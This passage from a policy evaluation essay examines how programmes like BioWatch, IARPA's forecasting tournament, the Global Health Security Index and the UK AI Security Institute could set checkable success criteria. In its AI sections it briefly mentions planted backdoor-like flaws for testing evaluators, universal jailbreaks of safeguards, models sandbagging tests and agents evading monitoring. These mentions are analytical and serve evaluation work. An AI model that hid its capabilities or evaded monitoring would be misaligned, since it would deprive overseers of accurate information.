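Simulated attacks can provide the first figure if the model uses the samplers' real positions and real weather records. Chamber tests, outdoor releases of harmless microbes and spiked filters can provide the second figure. Spiked filters are cheap, and they would be more useful if the amount of agent varied and laboratory staff didn't know which filters were spiked.

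Drills can supply the third figure if someone times them and records whether officials made the right decision. DHS reports more than 100 exercises and drills a year but gives no results. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program* reports that the department's inspector general found BioWatch no longer ran routine large-scale exercises. Both can be true, because the drills DHS counts may all be too small to rehearse a whole city's response.

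An AI institute could stage events in the same way. A developer could plant a hidden dangerous behaviour in a copy of a model and see whether the institute's testers find it, with a referee keeping the answer. As with killed spores, the weakness is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Even so, an institute that found three out of 20 planted flaws would learn that its testers miss most of them, which it could not learn from any number of years without an incident.

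### What DHS could have written in 2003

OMB's *Homeland Security Biowatch Program*, an entry in the White House budget office's list of federal programmes, describes the mission as maintaining a round-the-clock ability to detect and respond to a bioterrorist event. Officials could claim that a network met this goal even if it detected only very large releases. GAO asked instead for a requirement about "attacks of defined types and sizes with specified probabilities". A first draft of that requirement, with invented numbers, would have fitted on one page.

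| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agent | Anthrax first, with a separate requirement for each other agent by 2005 |
| Quantity | An outdoor release just large enough to make 10,000 people ill, based on an infectious dose that DHS fixes in a classified annex |
| Area | Any point in the 20 metropolitan areas, in weather drawn from the previous five years |
| Probability of detection | At least 80% of simulated attacks, using measured sensitivity and the samplers' real positions |
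| Time | An alarm within 36 hours of the release |
| False alarm rate | On average, no more than one per metropolitan area every five years |
| Verdict | A panel of outside scientists with security clearance, by the end of 2005 and after every major change to the system |

The infectious dose would have been the hardest part, because the best estimates for anthrax come from experiments on other primates. If anthrax is more infectious than estimated, a smaller release is enough to make 10,000 people ill, and the system is more likely to miss it. The panel could have dealt with this by publishing its verdict for high, middle and low estimates of the dose, or at least by saying whether the verdict changed between them.

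Anyone can check the false alarm rate against the record, because it needs no simulation. The limit would have allowed four alarms a year across 20 areas, and about six after the expansion in 2005. BioWatch would have failed in eight of its first nine years and passed from 2012 to 2014. With a limit of one alarm per area per year, it would have passed every year except possibly 2007. Someone choosing the limit today could therefore get almost any verdict they wanted. In 2003, DHS could have asked city health officials how many false alarms they would tolerate before they stopped taking alarms seriously.

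### Failed replacements, and BioWatch in 2026

DHS has tried three times to upgrade or replace BioWatch. The first attempt, Generation-3, was a "lab-in-a-box" that would collect samples, analyse them and report the result in under six hours. Congress provided $34.5 million for field testing in 2009, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. Auditors found that DHS leaders had settled on Generation-3 "in advance of any efforts to define the mission", the Los Angeles Times reported in 2012. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2012) recommended that the department re-examine the need for it before going further. DHS cancelled the purchase in April 2014 because it had decided that the advantages didn't justify the cost. It dropped a set of enhancements in 2018 as neither feasible nor affordable, and in March 2024 it gave up on a full replacement called BD21 because the key technologies were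 not mature enough.

The Generation-3 candidates had to meet written performance requirements, unlike the system they were meant to replace. Two companies' devices entered the tests in 2010, and one dropped out after failing to meet the requirements in one test. DHS could therefore tell clearly, without an attack, that a biological detector fell short. DHS now says that no upgrade has matched the current system's performance at the same or lower cost. The current system has thus become the standard for its successors, although nobody has established whether it is good enough.

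BioWatch is still running in 2026, under new management. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reported in May that the office in charge of BioWatch no longer existed and that DHS had dispersed the office's staff and functions. By July the money was coming through FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offered $35 million for field and laboratory work, with objectives such as maintaining "a robust biodetection capability". The "Successes and Impacts" listed in a DHS fact sheet from May are mostly outputs, including more than 1,100 training sessions a year.

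As evidence that BioWatch works, DHS says that national laboratories and other outside bodies have validated it and that it operates "well above benchmarks". DHS doesn't say what the benchmarks are. In 2015, they came from the system's past results. If they still do, beating them shows that the laboratories are consistent, but not that BioWatch can detect an attack.

The threat has also changed. Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, reports that new technologies are making DHS rethink how it detects biological agents. In November, DHS named eight finalists in a nearly $1 million contest for algorithms that can spot unknown threats as well as known ones. According to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026), DHS's reason is that traditional methods are not sufficient once attackers can design agents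 on a computer. A written requirement from 2003 that covered only known agents would have needed revising by now, but it would at least have shown what had to change.

### The department's defence

DHS was set up in 2002, when another attack seemed likely, and its officials preferred an immature system to a long wait. DHS also points out that BioWatch is older than the department's rules on buying equipment. These reasons are a good defence of the first 80 days but a poor one of the next 12 years, because officials could have written the requirements while the samplers were running. With even a bad first draft, the testers at Dugway and Los Alamos would have known what they were testing for.

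BioWatch costs about $89 million a year, or $1.8 billion over two decades, so the other argument, that some coverage is better than none, doesn't settle whether it is worth funding. That depends on its probability of detecting an attack, which DHS never established. DHS cites estimates that early warning could cut casualties by about a third. If there is a 10 per cent chance of one attack in 20 years that would make 10,000 people ill, and BioWatch would detect it 80 per cent of the time, the programme prevents about 270 illnesses on average, at nearly $7 million each. If it would detect the attack 20 per cent of the time, the cost is about $27 million each. Paying $7 million may be defensible for a disease as deadly as anthrax, especially since the cost per illness prevented would be lower in a larger attack. At $27 million, the money would probably do more good in ordinary disease surveillance,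 which also detects natural and accidental outbreaks.

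## Two measures fixed in advance and tested by events: the ACE forecasting tournament and the Global Health Security Index

The British cyber programme and BioWatch both started without a pass mark. In 2010, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies set one for ACE, a programme on forecasting world events, so it could check every year whether its contractors had reached it. In 2019, three organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could handle an epidemic. COVID-19 tested those scores almost immediately, but researchers are still working out in 2026 what the test showed.

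### The ACE tournament

Intelligence analysts often have to estimate the chance of a coup or a debt default without enough data for a statistical model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) hoped to get better estimates by combining many people's judgements and giving more weight to the people who tend to be right. It set out the test in its call for bids, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010). Five university teams took part between 2011 and 2015.

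Each team recruited its own volunteers. IARPA planned to give every team the same questions, about 100 a year, with deadlines from one month to more than a year away. One question, cited in *Compromising improves forecasting*, was whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the end of January 2012. Another, from *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Teams could combine their volunteers' answers however they liked but couldn't pay volunteers for accuracy. IARPA's testers could see each team's current probabilities at any time. They averaged each team's accuracy over the whole life of a question, so a team gained little from being right only on the last day.

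The testers recruited a separate control group of forecasters and took the plain average of their answers. Earlier researchers had found plain averages difficult to beat. The teams had to do 20 per cent better than the control group by the end of the first year, 35 per cent by the end of the second, 50 per cent by the third and more than 50 per cent by the fourth. IARPA also wanted people to understand the forecasts, so it required test users to score at least 85 per cent on a quiz about what the output meant, and at least 95 per cent a year later. Each year's funding depended partly on results. According to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, IARPA eliminated teams that did not meet its standards.

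The control group also provided the counterfactual. If 2012 was unusually unpredictable, both the teams and the control group would do worse, but the percentage gap between them would change much less than either group's score.

### The Brier score

IARPA's testers used a quadratic score, better known as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, (p − x)², where p is the forecaster's probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by members of one of the ACE teams, defines the score as a sum of squared gaps. Researchers who sum over both "yes" and "no" get figures twice as high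 (0.08 and 1.28 here), so comparing scores requires knowing which version each researcher used.

Forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance and answers p expects to score 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². That comes to 0.21 for an answer of 0.7, which is the lowest possible, 0.25 for a cautious 0.5 and 0.30 for a confident 1. This property would be useful in a success criterion, because an institute could not improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging.

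If the control group averaged a score of 0.20, a team needed 0.16 in the first year, 0.13 in the second and 0.10 in the third to meet the targets.

A Brier score means little without many questions. Suppose every event in a set of questions has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one team always forecasts 70 per cent while another always forecasts 60. The better team's expected lead is only 0.01 per question (0.21 against 0.22). It takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. IARPA's plan of 100 questions a year for four years was about enough. An institute that published five forecasts a year would need nearly 70 years.

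### ACE's results and limits

The Good Judgment Project, a team that included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year by a wide margin. Tetlock has put its lead over the control group at 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, so the team passed the final year's target at the first attempt. Either the method was much better than IARPA expected or the control group was weak. An outsider would need both the team's scores and the control group's to tell which. The project's own forecasts are in a public archive, but at least one person had trouble finding the rest. *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)*, a question posted on a web forum, calls the details of each team's yearly Brier scores and of the control group "oddly elusive". IARPA could easily have published a one-page table with this information.

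ACE was easy to score partly because it left out questions that would have been hard to score. The questions it asked typically had an answer within 12 months that someone could look up. Forecasters also can't be scored on events that nobody thought to ask about, which are often the worst surprises. IARPA measured the accuracy of forecasts, which was the outcome the programme aimed at, but it didn't measure decisions. Whether better forecasts lead to better intelligence work is a separate question.

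### Scoring surprises about AI

The UK institute began with the aim of minimising surprise from advances in AI. One way to measure surprise is to check what probability well-informed people gave beforehand to what then happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the scores.

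AI progress surprised both groups. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast would have scored. Across this result and three test scores for language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. The forecasters were too optimistic about another technology. They expected machines to be removing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

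Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula either. A trend line would therefore be a good baseline for forecasts about AI. It takes almost no work to produce, and if evaluators fix the formula in advance, nobody can accuse them of choosing a weak baseline.

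The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the panel's more recent questions. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table combines these last two sources. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

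| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert, April–May 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
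| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical panel member was further off than he was. He chose which forecasts to discuss, but he includes some that count against his thesis. He may have overestimated AI revenue, and he and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

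Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75 per cent. The 65 per cent figure depends on averaging within categories of prediction. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain why they prefer the lower figure, but they chose it after seeing the results.

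### Deadlines and judges for AI questions

A distant deadline can hide how much an event surprised forecasters. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of mathematical problems that each carry a large prize. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) covers 277 experts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of this happening by 2040. In September 2026, as Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems. If that counts as a yes, the median expert's Brier score is 0.16, which looks respectable even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. The two forecasts are closer than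 these scores suggest, because spreading the experts' 60 per cent evenly over the years to 2040 gives about 9 per cent by the end of 2027, for a score of 0.83. Asking the same question with several deadlines, including a near one, would give a better measure of surprise.

AI forecasts also tend to be wrong in the same direction. If language models improve faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will probably all be too low, so the four AI results from the 2022 tournament may provide little more evidence than one result would. The estimate of 340 questions assumed that the questions were independent, so more would be needed for AI.

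Some questions have no answer that anyone can look up. For one of these, the institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this roughly as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all desk work for no more than five times the cost. Having a judge and a threshold is better than having no resolution rule, but the weakness of this one is that the judges are also the forecasters. Such questions are also easy to misread, and the institute had to correct its launch report after critics pointed out an error in how it had presented one that depended on the panel's later opinion.

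Forecasts have become easy to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within the range of chance. IARPA needed a crowd of volunteers for its control group, but an AI institute could now get a comparison forecast from AI systems for every question it asks. It would be wise not to use a developer's current model for forecasts about that developer's next one.

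Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. An institute with an excellent Brier score for its forecasts of next year's test results would have shown that it follows the field closely, but its estimate of the risk of disaster could still be badly wrong.

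### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries designed the framework. Researchers scored each of 195 countries from 0 to 100 by answering 140 questions on matters such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospital capacity. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9, while New Zealand shared 35th place with 54.0.

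The index did poorly in the first comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared countries' scores with their deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, though the correlation was weak (0.31). In a model with other factors, the index did not significantly predict deaths, but the share of people aged 65 and over did. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

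*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the UK 35th. The Netherlands came last, although the index had ranked it third in the world. The correlation between the paper's ranking and the index's was −0.41, so countries rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

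This ranking deserves less weight than it received. It counts recoveries as heavily as deaths, and the recovery figures are unreliable. New Zealand's recovery rate is 124 per cent and Britain's is 0.45 per cent, presumably because Britain was hardly counting them. The data also stop two months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, when some countries had barely had their first wave.

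Any comparison based on reported deaths has a deeper problem, because a country with good laboratories and death records finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, and the index gives points for good laboratories and surveillance. Preparation can therefore raise the recorded death toll while lowering the real one. The same could easily happen with AI, because a company that looks harder for misbehaviour by its own models will have more incidents to report.

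### The 2023 reanalysis

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to fix both problems for 183 countries. They dealt with under-reporting by using excess deaths, the number of deaths in 2020 and 2021 above normal. They adjusted for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as in the US.

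An example with invented numbers shows how much the age adjustment matters. Suppose that in the US 1.5 per cent of people over 65 die, and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. At those rates, a country with 20 per cent of its people over 65 would have 3,800 deaths per million, and a country with 3 per cent over 65 would have 1,420. If both actually have 2,000, they look equally successful without the adjustment, but the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.53 in the older country and 1.41 in the younger one.

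The adjustment reversed the result, but the reversed result disappeared when a different source of death estimates was used. The main estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. The lower three rows show the change in the age-adjusted death ratio for each five extra points on the index, after allowing for national income.

| Source of death estimates | Adjustment | Result | Meaning |
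|---|---|---|---|
| IHME | None | Correlation +0.11 | No clear relation |
| IHME | Age | Correlation −0.39 | Higher scores, fewer deaths |
| IHME | Age and income | −0.21 | Higher scores, fewer deaths |
| WHO | Age and income | +0.07 | No clear relation |
| The Economist | Age and income | +0.01 | No clear relation |

Ledesma and colleagues argue that WHO and The Economist rely more on reported deaths, which are far too low in poorly prepared countries. They may be right. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. But almost all the figures for sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia come from statistical models because death records don't exist. IHME's model predicts deaths from other facts about a country. If some of those facts overlap with what the index measures, part of the correlation comes from the model itself.

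Of the index's categories, "risk environment", which covers politics, inequality and infrastructure, had the strongest correlation with the death ratio (−0.59). Within that category, the strongest correlation was for government effectiveness (−0.60). The parts that look most like preparing for an epidemic had much weaker correlations, at −0.12 for practising response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. Risk environment was the only category that still predicted lower deaths with the other two sets of estimates. The index may therefore have worked, as far as it did, mostly because well-governed countries score well on it. The United States still did badly after all the adjustments, with the 41st lowest death ratio out of 57 high-income countries.

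Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's publishers, but they published the results that went against them, and adjusting for age is clearly right. GHS Index staff were less careful on the index's website, where they wrote that the "vast majority" of strongly prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 is too weak to support that claim.

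### A verdict that kept moving

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between scores and deaths in the major EU countries and the UK also depended on the date. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of +0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that the link between higher scores and more deaths was largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

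In the later study *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, which covers the first 300 days of each country's epidemic, the result changed with each adjustment. For each 10 per cent increase in the index, reported death rates were 3 per cent higher. After correcting for missing data, death rates were 7 per cent lower, and after also correcting for age, they were 10 per cent lower. Only the last result is distinguishable from no effect, and only just. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) tested the index again, using five years of deaths in 59 countries.

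Each of these choices is defensible, but together they give researchers a lot of freedom. Two options each for age, income, death estimates and end date produce 16 possible analyses, and by 2021 anyone choosing among them could already see roughly what each would show. ACE left far less room for such choices because it scored forecasts directly against outcomes. Kabila was still president on 31 January 2012, for example, and that fact settled how each team's forecast on the question scored. The index measured laboratories and plans that were meant to reduce deaths, so researchers had to decide afterwards how to compare its scores with actual deaths.

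Ledesma and colleagues also write that the index was meant to list resources and plans, not to predict how countries would do in a crisis. This is a fair defence against the studies from 2020, but it also means that good results can't count as evidence for the index, and the same paper presents its own result as confirming that preparation works. Some evidence from before COVID-19 suggests that the index measures something real. The PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reports that the share of deaths from communicable diseases fell by 4.8 per cent for each ten extra points. Communicable diseases are a much more ordinary test than a new pandemic, though, and rich countries generally have both higher scores and fewer such deaths.

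The publishers could have avoided most of the argument by adding one sentence in October 2019, such as "In the first two years of the next pandemic that kills a million people, each ten extra points on the index will go with at least 10 per cent fewer excess deaths, adjusted for age and income, on WHO's estimates." They could not have known which age groups would be hit hardest, since COVID-19 mostly killed old people while the 1918 influenza killed many young adults. But they could have fixed the method of adjustment and filled in the age pattern later. The index would have failed this test, though it would probably have passed with IHME's estimates in place of WHO's. In 2019 the choice of estimates would have looked like a technicality, because nobody knew which would favour the index.

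Most of the measures available to AI institutes resemble the index more than the Brier score. For example, nobody knows how closely misuse is related to the hours a tester needs to get past a model's safeguards. An institute could start to find out by writing down, before a group of models comes out, which ones it expects to have the fewest confirmed cases of misuse per million users in their first six months. It would need to say who will count the cases and how to adjust for some companies looking harder for them than others.

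## The UK AI Security Institute

When the UK government launched its AI institute in November 2023, the stated aim was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. Ministers were still surprised three years later. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, summarises a warning from Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, that the most capable models, known as frontier models, were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This does not show that the institute failed, because the aim set no limit on how much surprise was too much, and ministers might have been more surprised without the institute. The institute, AISI, had also replaced the aim by then.

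### Three versions of the mission

By its first anniversary, in November 2024, AISI's mission was, in Ilott and Leung's words, to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". Its name changed three months later, and the mission on its website is now "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), AISI's director that year, says the new name reflects a clearer and more focused remit.

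The later versions are harder to check than the first, because forecasting scores can measure surprise, but it is less obvious how to measure whether a government understands something. One way is for AISI to give a quiz like IARPA's to 50 officials it has briefed and 50 in similar jobs it hasn't, with questions on topics such as how current models can help a novice hacker. If the briefed officials got 80 per cent of the answers right and the others got 50 per cent, that would be decent evidence that the briefings work.

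AISI's ultimate goal is public safety, since it wants governments to understand the risks "so they can keep the public safe". It lists three kinds of work: testing models and helping companies make them safer, informing policymakers in the UK and allied countries, and researching solutions. Together, the goal and the work are roughly a theory of change, but AISI leaves out the assumptions.

### Money, staff and legal status

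AISI, a directorate of DSIT, has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT (2026) allocates AISI £240 million from a research budget that runs to March 2030. That averages £60 million a year over four years, slightly less than the current budget, though the two figures may cover different things. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this AISI would receive.

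Ilott and Leung (2024) wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed, but they gave no date. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI still has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. When Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to the government about AI regulation in September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Because the 2024 plan had no deadline, critics and ministers can disagree about whether it is overdue or still under way.

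The people who would have to answer for an old target keep changing, so a target that nobody wrote down is unlikely to survive. Ilott was director in 2024 and Beaumont in 2025. By November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), shared the job. Leung, the chief technology officer in 2024, has stayed and became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Narayan now writes from the Cabinet Office, although AISI's website still places the institute in DSIT.

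### Ten achievements

Beaumont lists ten achievements for 2025. The table sorts them into inputs, outputs and outcomes, and lists suggested evidence that would show each had an effect outside AISI.

| Achievement | Type | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Published the first Frontier AI Trends Report | Output | A decision by a minister or company that relied on it |
| Tested more models than ever, over 30 in total | Output | Changes that developers made because of the tests |
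| Developed new methods of evaluation | Output | Other testers get more reliable results with them |
| Found critical flaws and helped to fix them | Output, with a claimed outcome | A count of fixes, confirmed by retests |
| Expanded its free testing software, now in use around the world | Output, with a claimed outcome | Tests that users would otherwise not have run, or would have run badly |
| Funded outside research, which attracted thousands of proposals | Input | Findings that developers put to use |
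| Ran exercises and briefings for government | Output | Faster or better decisions in a later exercise |
| Worked with other countries on measuring AI | Output | Countries act on one another's results |
| Expanded its work with leading developers | Input | Shared information that changed a test or a piece of advice |
| Strengthened its own mission, culture and leadership | Input | Only indirect, through the other nine |

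Some of these labels are debatable. A grant, for example, is an input to somebody's research, but one could also call it an output of AISI. Either way, only two of the ten include a claim about what other people did as a result, and Beaumont doesn't quantify either claim.

The claim about software is easier to confirm. AISI's main tool, Inspect, is a free program for running tests on AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. An outsider could ask ten of these users what they would have done without Inspect. AISI has probably made a real difference if most would have run fewer tests, but it has only saved them some trouble if most would have used a similar tool.

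The number of models tested is less impressive than it first appears. Ilott and Leung counted 16 in the first year. By December 2025 the total was "more than 30", so AISI tested at least 15 more in the second year, about the same pace. DSIT was still saying "more than 30" in July 2026. The exact totals may be higher, and the later tests were probably more thorough, since AISI had begun to look for early signs that models could copy themselves. But judging the count also requires knowing how many important models companies released. If they released 20 in the second year, AISI tested about three quarters of them, and if they released 60, it tested about a quarter.

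AISI published the Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of its own tests. It found that models' abilities in cyber security, biology, chemistry and software engineering had grown rapidly, and that safeguards had improved somewhat. Beaumont says the report replaces speculation with hard numbers. Those numbers are useful because they can become baselines for later criteria. AISI has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, and AISI now puts it at four to seven. If an institute regularly publishes this figure and predicts next year's, outsiders can hold it to that prediction.

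### Flaws found before release

The other, more important claimed outcome comes from AISI's work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Beaumont, this work revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. He adds that AISI worked with developers to "drive concrete mitigations". This is very similar to the hospital example.

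Beaumont gives a rough number for the flaws but none for the fixes. Developers could have fixed all of them or only a few, and he could have written the same paragraph. To confirm the claim, an outsider would need four things for each serious flaw:

- the date when AISI reported it and the date when the company released the model
- the developer's own log, which shows whether it already knew
- a retest of the version that the public received
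- a second retest with different wording, in case the developer blocked one phrasing and left similar ones open

AISI presumably has the first of these and could produce the two retests. Only the log requires the developer's help.

Beaumont's review reports that AISI and a company called Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as browsing the web or running programs. This is the largest number in the review but the least informative, because how bad it is depends on how many attacks people tried. A higher figure next year could mean that agents had become weaker or that more people were attacking them.

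The government sometimes counts fixes. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI helped identify and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. The announcement does not credit AISI with this result, but it shows that a count of fixes can be published without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

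Even confirmed fixes may not prevent much harm. An attacker who can't get help from a closed model can wait for an equally capable open one, whose safeguards users can remove. If AISI's figures for cyber tasks are typical, a fix to the best closed model delays such an attacker by four to seven months. The midpoint of that range has fallen from eight months to five and a half, so an equally good fix now provides about 30 per cent less delay. The delay can still be valuable if hospitals and banks use it to repair their systems, and the gap between closed and open models may be longer for biological weapons than for hacking. But an institute that reported only its fixes could show a steady record while the protection they provided shrank.

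### What a model test can establish

Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. A model that helps a tester plan an attack has the ability, but one that doesn't help may still have it. The tester may have asked badly or run out of time, or the model may have been hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Beaumont reports that AISI is experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging. Ilott and Leung accept the general point, writing that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses a model as safe.

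Testing before release can also come too late. A company can use a new model internally for months before selling it, and AISI's directors told the Prime Minister that companies are now using AI to build their next models. A model that passes every test in the two weeks before release could therefore already have helped design its successor. Burnham's proposal that independent experts might work inside the companies would address this better than more testing just before release.

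For these reasons, the number of models AISI tests and the number that do well are both poor measures of its success. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws its tests miss. One way to estimate this is to use planted flaws. Another is to wait six months after each release and count the serious flaws that other people have found. If AISI found 12 in a group of models and outsiders later found four more, its tests missed four of the 16 known flaws, or 25 per cent. This estimate would be too low if few outsiders were looking, so the judge would also have to report how many were. Still, AISI could start collecting these counts now without anyone's permission, since the work requires only public models and AISI's own files.

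### Advice to the Prime Minister

AISI's mission is to inform governments, and the best public evidence that it does so comes from the last week of November 2026. Its two directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November. The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That day he also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and four principles for an international agreement, the first of which is that humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

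Evaluators look for this kind of sequence in a theory-based evaluation: dated advice, a decision-maker who quotes it, and a decision. Burnham also told the MPs that his intervention had come partly from AISI. But he named conversations with AI companies and other leaders too, and some company leaders had been asking governments to act. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, so a letter from late November can't explain that promise, although earlier briefings might. An evaluator could learn more from drafts of the four principles written before and after AISI commented on them. If those drafts exist, officials can easily save them now, but they will be much harder to find in 2029.

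The parts of the letter that Burnham quoted would be difficult to score later. De Zoete and Burnikell write that they "remain highly uncertain" but believe that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which almost no outcome could prove wrong. AISI could express this uncertainty as a probability, for example "a 40 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, a company will release a frontier model whose agents evade the company's monitoring in more than one in ten of AISI's trials". With enough forecasts like this, AISI could measure how well it is achieving the aim it had in 2023.

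At the same hearing, Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI should not be blamed for this rise, or credited if the number fell in December, because victims may have become better at recognising AI in an attack, the models had certainly improved, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AISI's work.

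### How DSIT accounts for the institute

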